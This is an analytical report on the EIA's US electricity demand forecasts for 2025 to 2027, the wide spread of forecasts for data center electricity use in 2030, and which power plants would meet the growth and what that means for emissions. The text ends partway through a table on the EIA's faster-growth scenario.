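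In January the EIA expected growth of about 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027, according to E&E News' *EIA projects US electricity demand growth through 2027*. By November it expected faster growth in 2026 than in 2027.

Most monthly revisions were small. The median change to the 2027 total was 8 billion kWh, or about 0.2%, while the September cut was 42 billion. The forecasts for each sector show where the growth in 2027 went:

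| Expected growth in 2027, billion kWh | March issue | August issue | October issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 88 | 63 | 43 |
| Industrial | 43 | 42 | 28 |
| Residential | −3 | 16 | about −7 |
| Direct use and transportation | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total consumption** | **128** | **123** | **68** |

Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. The commercial growth forecast for 2027 had started to shrink before Texas paused new data center connections in August. Between March and August, the EIA raised its forecast of commercial sales in 2026 by 20 billion kWh and lowered its 2027 forecast by only 4 billion. It still expected nearly the same commercial sales in 2027, but with more of the increase coming in 2026.

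After August, the EIA cut its forecast of 2027 growth in combined commercial and industrial electricity use by about a third, from 105 billion kWh to 71 billion. It also changed its household forecast for that year from growth to a decline, mainly because the hot summer raised the 2026 figure. The cut to forecast total growth therefore overstates how much the EIA lowered its expectations for data centers and factories.

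### The December 2025 cut

In December 2025, the EIA cut its forecast of demand growth in ERCOT from 15.7% to 9.6% for 2026 and from 6.0% to 5.0% for 2025. Demand from large customers had evidently come online more slowly than the EIA had expected.

The EIA also lowered its 2026 forecast for national generation by utilities and independent power producers, from 4,382 billion kWh to 4,327 billion. Utility Dive attributed that cut of 55 billion kWh to ERCOT. The new growth rates would reduce ERCOT's 2026 demand by roughly 35 billion kWh, so ERCOT probably accounts for most of the cut but not all.

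The EIA was right to lower its forecast for Texas, but it did not lower it enough. According to the August issue, ERCOT's load was only 1.8% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and the EIA forecast growth of 2.3% for the whole year. A mild winter explains part of the shortfall, because load grew by less than 1% in the first quarter and 2.5% in the second.

The EIA's original forecast was far too high for Texas but nearly right for the country as a whole, so cutting the national forecast turned out to be a mistake. In November 2026 the agency estimated that the same group of power plants would generate almost 4,390 billion kWh that year, slightly more than the forecast it had abandoned a year earlier. Generation in 2025 was about 20 billion kWh higher than the December issue implied, and the summer of 2026 was hot.

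### The Texas cut of August and September 2026

On 11 August, eight days after Texas announced its pause, the EIA lowered its forecast of ERCOT's load growth in 2027 from 14% to 6%. That removed about 40 billion kWh from the forecast for Texas. The forecast for national consumption in 2027 fell by only 8 billion kWh.

Most of the national cut came a month later, in September, when the EIA lowered its forecast of 2027 sales in the West South Central division, which includes Texas, by 39 billion kWh. That accounts for nearly all of the 42 billion kWh cut in forecast national consumption. The EIA linked the lower sales forecast to the pause but did not explain why it had changed the load forecast first.

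The regional figures in the EIA's August forecast were inconsistent. They showed ERCOT's load rising by 28 billion kWh in 2027, while sales in the four-state division that includes Texas rose by 64 billion. ERCOT supplies most of Texas, so Oklahoma, Louisiana, Arkansas and the rest of Texas would have needed implausibly fast growth to make up the difference.

The August figures for PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid, have the opposite problem. They show PJM's load rising by 51 billion kWh in 2027, but total sales in the four census divisions that PJM partly covers rising by only 34 billion kWh. The 5.7% growth rate for PJM is therefore doubtful.

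The mismatch already existed in March, when the EIA expected generation in ERCOT to rise by 35 billion kWh in 2026 but sales in the whole West South Central division to rise by only 15 billion. ERCOT has few connections to other grids, so extra generation there must mostly serve Texan customers. A change in the EIA's growth rate for ERCOT may therefore appear late or only partly in national consumption, so sales forecasts are the better guide to the national total.

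### The November update

In November, the EIA raised its figure for 2025 by 21 billion kWh, its forecast for 2026 by 18 billion and its forecast for 2027 by 14 billion. Because each year's total was raised by less than the previous year's, expected growth fell slightly in both 2026 and 2027. The November figures put growth in 2026 at 90 billion kWh. Subtracting the old 2025 figure of 4,195 billion from the new 2026 forecast of 4,306 billion would overstate that growth as 111 billion.

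The EIA's November figure for generation in 2025 is 4,425 billion kWh, slightly below August's 4,430 billion, so the agency does not seem to have found that power plants produced more that year. If net imports are unchanged, it now counts about 26 billion kWh less as losses and unaccounted-for electricity. The EIA may have replaced estimates based on its monthly sample of utilities with results from its annual survey, but it gives no reason for the revision.

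The EIA now expects households to use 1,546 billion kWh in 2026, commercial customers 1,557 billion and industry 1,061 billion. It expects commercial customers to use 11 billion kWh more than households, up from 8 billion in the earlier forecast. The forecast for industry is 3 billion kWh below the record set in 2000, so a small upward revision could mean a new industrial record in 2026 instead of 2027.

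### Comparing forecasts with results

Two late EIA forecasts for 2025 were within 0.1% of the first published total of 4,195 billion kWh. ENGIE Resources' *EIA, IEA Demand Forecasts*, an undated note by an energy supplier, quotes an EIA forecast of 4,191 billion kWh, apparently from after May 2025. In December 2025 the agency expected 4,199 billion, according to Reuters' *US power use to reach record highs in 2025 and 2026* (2025), though by then the EIA already had data for much of the year.

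The EIA has since revised 2025 consumption to 4,216 billion kWh, which raises those errors to 0.6% and 0.4%. It had also raised its total for 2024, from the 4,097 billion kWh given by ENGIE Resources to the 4,110 billion that Reuters reported in December 2025. Both revisions were larger than the errors the late forecasts first appeared to have.

For 2026, the best available comparison is the November forecast minus the 21 billion kWh that the EIA added to 2025. That gives 4,285 billion kWh on the basis that the EIA used from February to October:

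| Year forecast | Date of forecast | Forecast, billion kWh | Outcome or latest estimate, old basis | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | After May 2025 | 4,191 | 4,195 | −0.1% |
| 2025 | December 2025 | 4,199 | 4,195 | +0.1% |
| 2026 | December 2025 | 4,267 | 4,285 | −0.4% |
| 2026 | January 2026 | 4,256 | 4,285 | −0.7% |
| 2026 | April 2026 | 4,244 | 4,285 | −1.0% |

The EIA's forecast for 2026 became less accurate between December and April, even though the agency had more data by then. A mild start to the year led it to lower its forecast of household electricity use shortly before a very hot summer.

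The forecast is much more reliable for total electricity use than for growth, because an error of 1% in the total can be a large error in growth. In April the EIA expected consumption to grow by 49 billion kWh in 2026, and it now expects 90 billion.

The EIA's forecasts of growth in 2025 were also close. In July 2025 it expected national retail sales of electricity to grow by 2.2% a year, and they grew by about 2.1% in 2025. In June 2025 it raised its forecast for that year's growth in commercial electricity use from 2% to 3%, and the result was 2.9%, according to the EIA. Its forecast for commercial growth in 2026 was less accurate. It predicted 5% in June 2025 but put the figure at 3.7% in October 2026.

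In December 2025, the EIA noted that its forecast of US carbon dioxide emissions for 2025 was 1.9% higher than it had been in January. The agency cited natural gas prices and additional electricity demand, which had both led coal plants to run more. It did not say how much higher demand was than it had expected.

Electricity consumption rose by only 22 billion kWh, or 1.1%, in the first half of 2026, so it would have to rise by 71 billion kWh, or 3.3%, in the second half to reach October's forecast. That is plausible because August and September were hot, and retail sales rose by about 18 billion kWh in August alone. The EIA kept its growth forecast almost unchanged in November, with another month of evidence.

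### Errors from weather and from large customers

The EIA's March forecast for the first half of 2026 was almost exactly right in total, but only because errors for different customers canceled out:

| First half of 2026, billion kWh | March forecast | Figure in August issue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential sales | 726 | 720 | −6 |
| Commercial sales | 728 | 739 | +11 |
| Industrial sales | 517 | 514 | −3 |
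| **All retail sales** | **1,975** | **1,977** | **+2** |

Mild weather probably explains most of the household error, while the commercial error more likely comes from data centers. Commercial sales were 24 billion kWh higher than in the first half of 2025, almost twice the 13 billion increase the EIA expected in March.

Two divisions account for nearly all of the net commercial error. Sales were 6.5 billion kWh higher than forecast in the South Atlantic, which includes Virginia, and 4.2 billion kWh higher in West South Central. Those divisions contain the country's two largest data center markets. Smaller errors in the other divisions almost canceled each other out.

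The EIA has both overestimated and underestimated growth in demand from large customers. In late 2025 it expected far too much growth on the Texas grid (ERCOT), and in March 2026 it expected too little growth in commercial sales in the division that includes Texas. Both errors were possible because the EIA's load and sales forecasts for Texas did not match. ERCOT's load also includes households, which used less electricity during the mild winter, and industry, whose purchases in the division fell in the first half of the year.

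The EIA has published only one test of a different growth rate, and it covered only faster growth. In that analysis, based on the February outlook, the agency assumed that demand in regions with many data centers would grow 50% faster than forecast. Its main forecast at the time was that ERCOT's load would grow by an average of 10% a year through 2027. By August, it had lowered that average to about 4%.

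Weather and large customers have caused revisions of similar size. The household forecast for 2026, which mainly followed the weather, fell and then rose by 33 billion kWh. The September cut to West South Central sales in 2027 was 39 billion kWh. Each revision is a little under 1% of national consumption.

Forecast errors from ordinary weather would partly cancel out over time, because a hot August adds to one year's total but the next summer may be mild. A run of data center delays would make the forecast too high year after year. If a data center opens a year late, its electricity use is missing from every month of that year, and the delay may also hold up later buildings on the same site.

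### How secure are the two records?

The EIA publishes a single figure for each year's consumption, with no margin of error. Its recent errors are a rough guide to how far off a forecast might be, but they cover only two years, and demand grew in both. They don't show how well the agency would predict a recession or a sudden fall in data center construction.

The forecast for 2026 is 90 billion kWh above the revised total for 2025. When the EIA completed its November forecast, less than two months of the year remained. Consumption would miss the record only if the EIA's estimates for earlier months were badly wrong, or if Americans used about 13% less electricity in November and December than expected, a larger drop than a mild start to winter could cause.

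The EIA expects electricity consumption in 2027 to exceed the 2026 level by 64 billion kWh. The closest comparison is its December 2025 forecast, which put growth in 2026 at 68 billion kWh. The EIA now expects growth of 90 billion kWh that year, 22 billion more. If growth in 2027 fell short of the forecast by that amount, consumption would still set a record.

A larger shock could remove most of the growth expected in 2027. In 2023 households bought 59 billion kWh less than the year before. The October forecast already includes a fall of about 7 billion kWh in household sales in 2027, so a repeat of 2023 would take another 52 billion kWh from the expected growth, and total consumption would rise by only 12 billion kWh. If the EIA also cut its forecast again by as much as it did in September, consumption would fall by about 30 billion kWh and 2027 would not set a record.

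## Why do forecasts beyond 2027 disagree so widely?

Recent forecasts of US data center electricity use in 2030 range from 380 billion kWh to about 865 billion, compared with about 234 billion in 2025. Forecasters disagree most about how much equipment companies will install and how heavily they will use it. Because growth compounds, modest differences in these assumptions lead to very large differences in the forecasts for 2030.

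### The 2030 forecasts on one scale

Some forecasters base their estimates on server shipments. In their June 2026 update for Berkeley Lab, Smith and colleagues used market researchers' shipment forecasts to extend their estimates of data center electricity use to 2030. Their main figure for that year is 649 billion kWh, within a range of 521 billion to 843 billion. The IEA also starts from shipments, but it allows for shortages of equipment and grid connections. In April 2025 it expected US data centers to use 425 billion kWh in 2030, according to Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption*. A year later, the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) left the agency's worldwide forecast for 2030 almost unchanged at 950 billion kWh.

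EPRI counts building projects instead. Its *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs*, published in February 2026, gives a range of 380 billion to 790 billion kWh. For the low figure, EPRI assumes that most of the data centers now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning will open by 2030. For the high figure, it assumes that everything in both groups will open, plus 30% of projects in early planning.

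A third method is to add up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators make for their own areas. The *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), from the power consulting firm Grid Strategies, projects that data centers will add about 90 GW to peak demand between 2025 and 2030. If they use 80% of that on average, they would add about 630 billion kWh a year, bringing data centers' total annual use to roughly 865 billion kWh in 2030.

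The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, also compiles forecasts from the industry. In January 2026, it projected that summer peak demand would rise by 224 GW, or 24%, over ten years, with new data centers accounting for most of the increase, Utility Dive reported. The underlying forecasts date from mid-2025, according to Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*.

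Two commercial forecasts fall between these extremes. S&P Global Energy's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives 728 billion kWh in 2030. Slides by the consulting firm McKinsey show about 700 billion in 2030 and 1,300 billion in 2035.

| Forecaster | Date | Method | US data centers in 2030, billion kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | April 2025 | Server shipments, with allowance for bottlenecks | 425 |
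| EPRI | February 2026 | Projects under construction or planned | 380–790 |
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | Server shipments | 649 (521–843) |
| McKinsey | 2026 | Company's own demand model | about 700 |
| S&P Global Energy | 2026 | Market research | 728 |
| Grid Strategies | November 2025 | Utility forecasts | about 865, converted from 90 GW |
| NERC | January 2026 | Industry forecasts | Peak demand from all customers up 224 GW by 2035 |

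Forecasts disagree partly because they start from different estimates of how much electricity data centers use now. S&P Global Energy starts from 366 billion kWh in 2025, over 50% more than the Berkeley Lab estimate. It therefore has the higher total for 2030, even though it expects less growth, 362 billion kWh compared with Berkeley Lab's 415 billion. EPRI (2026) also includes cryptocurrency mining in its capacity estimates, while Berkeley Lab leaves it out.

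The IEA and Berkeley Lab forecasts are hard to reconcile, even though their methods are similar. If US data centers used 649 billion kWh in 2030 and the IEA's worldwide total were right, data centers elsewhere would use about 300 billion kWh. That is only 30 to 50 billion kWh more than in 2025, which is implausibly little growth for a group that includes China and Europe. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference between the forecasts to different assumptions about chip and server shipments.

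### Why percentages can mislead

Forecasters often express data center demand as a share of US electricity use, so their figures also depend on a forecast of total use. Smith and colleagues say that 649 billion kWh would be 11.8% of the total in 2030. EPRI's high case is only about a fifth larger in kilowatt-hours, but its share is 17%, which implies a lower forecast of total use.

The percentages differ because they are calculated from different totals. Smith and colleagues divide by NERC's forecast, which works out to about 5,500 billion kWh, while EPRI's high case implies a total of about 4,650 billion. If national consumption reached the EIA's November forecast of 4,370 billion kWh for 2027 and then grew by 2% a year, Berkeley Lab's 649 billion would be 14% of the total.

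NERC's total looks much too high. US demand would have to grow by about 6% a year for three years from the EIA's 2027 forecast to reach it, even after allowing for losses on the wires. The EIA expects growth of 1.5% in 2027. Grid Strategies found similarly fast growth in utilities' forecasts. Its slides, published by NASEO, the association of state energy officials, show electricity use growing by 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2030, faster than in any decade since the 1960s.

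NERC and Grid Strategies rely on much the same kind of utility forecasts, so their agreement is weak evidence that the growth will happen.

### The EIA's projections to 2050

The EIA's long-range projections assume much slower growth. *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), released on 8 April, contains 11 scenarios that run to 2050, which the agency describes as alternative futures rather than predictions. The main scenario, the Counterfactual Baseline, keeps the laws and regulations of December 2025 in place, and the EIA warns against treating it as the most likely case.

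Total electricity use grows by 0.9% to 1.6% a year across the scenarios, according to the American Public Power Association. EPRI expects growth of 2% to 3.6% a year, depending on its data center scenario. At 0.9% a year, the country would use about 5,300 billion kWh in 2050, less than NERC's forecast implies for 2030 before losses are subtracted.

The EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) projects that servers will use 446 billion kWh in 2050 in the baseline case and 818 billion in a high-demand case. These figures exclude cooling, storage and networking. Servers used about 7% of commercial electricity in 2025, or roughly 105 billion kWh, so their use would grow by an average of 6% to 9% a year. Berkeley Lab expects total data center use to grow by more than 20% a year through 2030.

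Berkeley Lab's figures imply that servers alone will use about 425 billion kWh in 2030. The EIA's baseline reaches almost the same level 20 years later.

The EIA's two cases differ partly because they make different assumptions about server efficiency, which can't be checked against data today. The baseline assumes that after 2040 the average power draw of servers falls by 10% every three years, beyond the usual improvement, which would cut it by about 30% by 2050. The high-demand case has no such improvement, and Utility Dive reports that the stock of AI servers in that case grows exponentially until 2050.

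### How many chips will companies install?

Forecasts of chip shipments are most reliable for the period that existing orders cover, which is six months to two years. Smith and colleagues used data from late 2025, so orders could support their figures through late 2027 at most. But if servers last five years, the AI servers running in 2030 will be those shipped from 2026 to 2030, and the figures for most of those shipments are still market forecasts.

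Smith and colleagues compared successive releases of IDC's data and found that IDC had cut its forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half. IDC raised its revenue forecasts at the same time, because companies were buying fewer but more powerful and expensive chips. An electricity forecast based only on the number of chips would have missed the extra power each one draws.

Berkeley Lab estimated that if companies installed 15% fewer AI chips in the United States than expected, data centers would use 578 billion kWh in 2030 instead of 649 billion.

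A shortage of memory chips currently limits how many AI servers manufacturers can build. The IEA reports that memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. It expects the shortage to last until at least late 2027, because a new chip factory takes about two years to start production. Analysts estimate that until then, memory makers can supply enough for about 25 GW of AI servers a year worldwide.

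Data centers also need equipment from the power industry. According to the IEA, buyers wait two to three years for transformers and about five for gas turbines, while a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. A turbine ordered in 2026 might therefore arrive too late to affect the 2030 figure. The Berkeley Lab forecast does not allow for such delays.

### How many projects will open, and how fully will they run?

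Forecasts based on building projects can be too high because companies cancel some projects and file duplicate requests for others. Counting chips avoids the duplicates because a company can install each chip in only one building.

Grid Strategies used this difference to check the utilities' forecasts. Its slides compare the 90 GW of data center growth that utilities forecast with two benchmarks, one based on chip shipments and the other on data centers scheduled to open by 2029. The benchmarks gave about 60 GW and 65 GW, which suggests that utilities have overstated growth by 40% to 50%. With the same 80% conversion, the benchmarks come to 655 billion to 690 billion kWh in 2030, close to the Berkeley Lab estimate.

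Forecasters have little historical data on many of these new customers (Wilson and Meyer, *Forecasting for Large Loads*, 2025), so it is hard to know how much of its capacity a new site will use.

A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose that US data centers have 50 GW of grid capacity today and use half of it on average, which is 219 billion kWh a year. Developers plan another 150 GW by 2030. Forecasters agree on those numbers but disagree about how much of the planned capacity will open and how fully all the sites will run:

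| Total use in 2030, billion kWh | Sites use 50% of capacity | Sites use 70% of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of planned capacity opens (110 GW in all) | 482 | 675 |
| 80% of planned capacity opens (170 GW in all) | 745 | 1,042 |

Changing both assumptions more than doubles the total, from 482 billion to 1,042 billion kWh, and more than triples the increase over today's level, from 263 billion to 823 billion kWh. Both sets of assumptions are defensible. Data centers are thought to use about half their grid capacity now, but Smith and colleagues report that the industry is trying to raise that share.

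The same uncertainty affects forecasts based on chips. In one of Berkeley Lab's scenarios, AI servers that answer users' requests are busier and draw more power when idle than in the main forecast. This raises data centers' projected total use in 2030 from 649 billion to 782 billion kWh, with the same number of servers. The difference of 133 billion kWh is more than the EIA expects the whole country's electricity use to grow in 2026.

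### Will efficiency keep up with growth in AI use?

AI is quickly becoming more energy-efficient. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Leading AI chips do 30% to 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, and better software has contributed even more. Google reported that the energy used by a typical text request to its Gemini model fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours.

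At that level, text requests add little to electricity demand. The IEA calculates that 10 billion requests a day, at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour each, would use about 3.6 billion kWh a year. That is less than 1% of what data centers use worldwide.

But people are also giving AI much larger tasks. An AI agent can plan a job, use other software and check its own work, so it may run a model many times before it finishes. The IEA estimates that graphics processors use about 0.05 watt-hours of electricity for a simple text response from a medium-sized model, and about 50 watt-hours for a moderate agent task with step-by-step reasoning. Ten billion such agent tasks a day would use about 180 billion kWh a year.

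Even if efficiency improved tenfold, the agent task would still use 100 times as much electricity as the original text response. Efficiency also makes AI cheaper, which encourages people to use it more. When the extra use outweighs the savings, economists call it the Jevons paradox.

No forecaster knows how these effects will balance in 2030. AI companies have published figures for individual text requests but not a breakdown of how they will use their planned capacity. The IEA therefore tests several cases. Its High Efficiency case assumes the same demand for AI services as its main forecast, but with smaller models and more efficient software. Its Lift-Off case assumes faster adoption and fewer bottlenecks.

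More efficient software lowers electricity use in the chip-based forecasts only if companies buy fewer chips or leave them idle for longer. If software becomes twice as efficient but companies still buy every chip they can get, those chips will do more work without using less electricity.

### The case that forecasts are too high

People have overestimated the electricity use of computers before. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and that half of the grid would power the digital economy within a decade. They assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times the real figure.

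Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Berkeley Lab, and his colleagues concluded that the calculation overstated the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. A later study at the lab found that all US office and network equipment used about 2% of the country's electricity.

A more careful forecast also proved too high. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency warned Congress that data centers could use more than 100 billion kWh a year by 2011 if trends continued. Berkeley Lab later estimated that they used only about 70 billion kWh in 2014. The financial crisis slowed server purchases, and companies learned to run several programs on one machine instead of leaving many machines nearly idle.

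These savings continued through the 2010s. Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues estimated in the journal *Science* in 2020 that computing in the world's data centers rose more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use rose by only 6%. Companies bought more efficient servers and moved their work from small server rooms to large cloud data centers, which need much less cooling for the same computing.

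Skeptics can also point out that utilities forecast more demand than chip shipments support, and that the EIA repeatedly cut its own forecasts for Texas. Local opposition is growing too. The IEA cites a count of 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

### The reply

Those who expect rapid growth can point to what companies are already spending. Large technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centers, and the IEA expects leading companies to spend $715 billion in 2026. That is more than the whole US energy sector invested in 2024. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the largest AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months.

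The 1999 claim also differed from today's forecasts because it was about how much electricity computers were already using. Other researchers measured the equipment and showed that Huber and Mills were wrong. Today's estimates for recent years agree fairly well with each other and with electricity sales, and the disagreement is mainly about future use.

Companies can't easily repeat the savings of the 2010s either. AI data centers already have such efficient cooling that eliminating all their overhead would save just 13% of their electricity, less than one year's expected growth. Chips and software can still improve, but electricity use grew over the past two years even as they improved.

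Forecasts have been too low as well as too high. In 2016, Berkeley Lab expected US data center demand to stay almost flat until 2020. By the end of 2024, it estimated that demand had tripled over the previous decade. In 2024, EPRI's highest scenario for 2030 was 403 billion kWh, as Energy Central reported, and its lowest is now 380 billion.

Spending is strong evidence of growth, but it doesn't show which forecast is right. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data center, including its computers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. At that price, $715 billion would pay for 14 to 18 GW. If those data centers ran at 60% of capacity, they would add 75 to 94 billion kWh a year worldwide, which is about the growth in the IEA's main forecast. Berkeley Lab expects growth of 83 billion kWh a year in the United States alone, so spending would probably have to keep rising to match that.

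Companies may struggle to finance new data centers. Spending in 2026 will absorb almost all the cash that the largest technology companies generate, and they are borrowing more. The IEA found that investors became more cautious between October 2025 and February 2026. If lenders lose confidence, companies could cut their orders for 2028 and later, though servers already installed would keep running.

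The historical record therefore gives good reason to doubt the highest forecasts, especially those that add up utilities' requests, but little reason to expect demand to level off before 2030. A total between the IEA's 425 billion kWh and Berkeley Lab's 649 billion would fit the current evidence better than either extreme of the published range.

### What a two-year forecast can tell us

The EIA's forecast for 2027 is more consistent with the slower forecasts. Berkeley Lab expects data center use to reach 464 billion kWh in 2028, which implies growth of about 72 billion kWh in 2027. In its November outlook, the EIA expects electricity use by all customers to grow by only 64 billion kWh that year. Steady growth to the IEA's 2030 figure would add about 36 billion kWh of data center use in 2027, which is within the 28 to 43 billion kWh that the EIA's October sales forecasts leave for data centers.

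Actual sales will be a better test of the longer forecasts than the two-year forecast, which is itself a prediction. If commercial sales rise by about 40 billion kWh in 2027, Berkeley Lab's projected growth will look too fast, unless many new data centers generate their own power or count as industrial customers. An increase of 70 billion kWh or more would make the IEA's figure look too low.

Even an accurate figure for data centers' electricity use in 2027 would leave a wide range of possible use in 2030. Suppose they use 290 billion kWh in 2027. Their use in 2030 would then be 407 billion kWh if it grew by 12% a year, or 637 billion if it grew by 30% a year.

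Slow growth in 2027 could also have several causes. Texas may still be holding up finished projects, and the memory shortage may last through the EIA's whole forecast period. Either problem would delay some demand rather than eliminate it. If companies had canceled orders because they could not sell enough AI services, growth would probably stay lower, but the 2027 electricity figures might look the same. The EIA will publish its first monthly forecast for 2028 in January 2027.

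## Which power plants would meet the demand, and what if it grew faster?

The EIA expects electricity generation from solar and wind farms to increase by more than demand does over 2026 and 2027. This is the main reason national carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions stay roughly flat in its forecast while electricity use sets records. If demand grew faster than forecast, however, gas and coal plants would supply nearly all of the extra electricity, and wholesale prices in Texas could rise sharply.

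### The forecast mix

The shares below come from the EIA's November outlook, with gaps filled from its October issue. The 2027 shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| Share of US generation | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 40% | close to 40% | close to 40% |
| Nuclear | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Coal | 17% | 16% | 15% |
| Wind | 11% | 11% | 12% |
| Solar | 7% | 8% | nearly 10% |
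| Hydropower | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Other | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A change of one percentage point is more than 40 billion kWh, so these small shifts are large compared with the growth in demand. The EIA's September outlook gave growth rates for each source, which can be applied to approximate output in 2025:

| Billion kWh, estimated | 2025 | Change in 2026 | Change in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 296 | +62 | +64 |
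| Wind | 470 | +33 | +25 |
| Natural gas | 1,690 | +34 | +17 |
| Coal | 731 | −58 | −40 |

The EIA rounds its growth rates to whole percentages, so the figures for gas could be off by about 8 billion kWh a year. Even so, solar and wind together add about 184 billion kWh in two years, more than the 154 billion kWh of growth in consumption that the EIA forecast in the same issue.

The growth depends on a lot of construction. Developers planned to open a record 86 GW of power plants and batteries in 2026, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The November outlook includes 72 GW of new solar and 20 GW of new wind over 2026 and 2027. In 2025, a gigawatt of solar panels produced a little over 2 billion kWh, about a quarter of what they would produce at full power all year, and a gigawatt of wind turbines produced about 3 billion.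 At those rates, the new solar and wind farms should generate more than 200 billion kWh a year once they are all running.

Some of the new solar plants may open late. The country had 167 GW of large-scale solar capacity by August 2026, Headwaters Wire reports, and the EIA expects 183 GW by the end of the year and 223 GW by the end of 2027. Developers would have to finish 16 GW in the last four months of 2026 and another 40 GW in 2027, compared with 29 GW in all of 2025. If 10 GW opened a year late, other plants would have to produce about 21 billion kWh more.

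Power companies could also install more than 26 GW of batteries in 2027 (Walton, 2026, *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met by renewables*). Batteries can store solar power at midday and release it in the evening, but they don't generate electricity.

Coal plants with a combined capacity of 13 GW are due to close by the end of 2027. Those closures are uncertain too, because utilities and the Trump administration have been trying to keep coal plants open, according to E&E News' *Coal is booming. Here's what it means for climate pollution*. But plants that stay open may not run much, as the EIA expected in February that some coal plants would sit idle while still connected to the grid.

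The mix also varies by region. About half of the growth in solar output is in ERCOT and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the Midwest. The EIA's *Electricity generation from solar could exceed coal in ERCOT* forecasts 78 billion kWh of solar power in ERCOT in 2026, compared with 60 billion from coal. In its September outlook, the EIA expects gas to lead the growth in generation in PJM in 2026, and gas, coal and wind to lead it in 2027.

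### Why emissions stay flat

The EIA expects US energy-related CO₂ emissions to fall from 4,916 million metric tons in 2025 to 4,844 million in 2026, then rise slightly to 4,856 million in 2027. These totals include emissions from cars, factories and heating as well as from power plants, which produced about 30% of the 2025 total.

Lower coal generation accounts for most of the fall in emissions forecast for 2026. Coal releases far more CO₂ per kilowatt-hour than gas, so emissions drop when gas, wind or solar replaces it. The EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026) provides figures for a rough estimate. In 2025 coal plants generated 85 billion kWh more than the year before and released 78 million tons more CO₂, or about 0.92 kilograms per kWh. Gas plants generated 64 billion kWh less and released 23 million tons less, or about 0.36 kilograms per kWh. At those rates,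 the changes in coal and gas generation forecast for 2026 would cut emissions by about 41 million tons, more than half of the national decline. The EIA also expects Americans to burn less gasoline and diesel in 2026.

Emissions can rise or fall when electricity use is at a record. In 2025 power plants' emissions rose by 4%, even though solar generation grew by 34%, because gas had become more expensive and power companies burned more coal. Gas for power plants was 9% cheaper in the second and third quarters of 2026 than a year earlier, and coal generation fell by 11% in the first half of the year, according to the EIA's August outlook. Canary Media's *Power sector emissions set to fall in US amid lower coal use* reports that the power sector is on track to emit less in 2026 despite record demand and federal support for coal.

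The EIA expects gas for power plants to be another 19% cheaper in 2027, which would reduce coal use further. But it also expects businesses and factories to burn more gas themselves and diesel use to rise, which would cancel out the benefit of using less coal. The gas that businesses burn could include fuel for data centers' own turbines, though the outlook does not mention these turbines.

### Average and marginal supply

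A new data center's effect on power generation is the difference between the grid with it and the same grid without it. The plants that produce more because of the extra demand are called the marginal supply. Their mix can differ from the forecast mix of 40% gas, 18% nuclear and other sources, which is the average supply.

Suppose a grid needs 50 GW one evening. Nuclear plants supply 5 GW, wind farms 10 GW and solar farms 5 GW, and all of them are producing as much as they can. Gas plants supply 25 GW and coal plants the other 5 GW. If a data center then starts up and draws 1 GW, gas or coal plants have to burn more fuel to supply it. On average, 40% of the grid's electricity is free of direct carbon emissions, but none of the extra gigawatt is. When a grid has more wind or solar power than it can use, however, the data center could run on electricity that would otherwise go to waste.

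The EIA's revisions follow this pattern. Between August and September it cut its forecast for US consumption in 2027 by 42 billion kWh, mostly because of the pause in Texas. Its growth rates for the two years imply that it lowered its forecasts for 2027 generation from gas and coal by roughly 25 billion kWh each. Allowing for rounding, those two reductions account for the whole cut.

The difference matters most for emissions. The 1 GW data center in the earlier example uses 7.0 billion kWh a year. Ignoring losses on the wires, its annual emissions would depend on which plants one assigns to it:

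| Assumed supply | CO₂ per kWh | CO₂ per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average US mix in 2025 | 0.35 kg | 2.4 million tons |
| Gas only | 0.36 kg | 2.5 million tons |
| Three-quarters gas, one-quarter coal | 0.50 kg | 3.5 million tons |
| Coal only | 0.92 kg | 6.4 million tons |

The average power mix and gas alone give nearly the same emissions estimate, because the average includes some coal as well as carbon-free power. The average is misleading mainly where coal plants have spare capacity, because a data center there could cause more than twice the emissions estimated from the national average.

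Over a longer period, demand can also lead companies to build new plants. If a technology company paid for a solar farm that nobody would otherwise have built, its data center would cause fewer emissions than the table shows. The EIA's forecast covers only two years, which leaves little time to build new plants.

### The EIA's faster-growth scenario

In March 2026 the EIA tested what would happen if demand grew faster than in its February outlook. It raised the growth rates for 2026 and 2027 by half in regions with a lot of data center development, and added one percentage point a year in the others. It added no power plants, and assumed that gas would cost power plants about $0.50 more per million British thermal units (MMBtu), the standard unit for pricing gas. It then used a power market model to estimate which plants would run and what wholesale electricity would cost.

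Wholesale prices are what suppliers pay for bulk power, usually per megawatt-hour (MWh), which is 1,000 kWh. Retail bills also cover other costs, including wires. Utility Dive gives the growth rates for ERCOT and PJM and the original price forecast for ERCOT:

| | February forecast | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT load growth, average per year | 10% | 15% |
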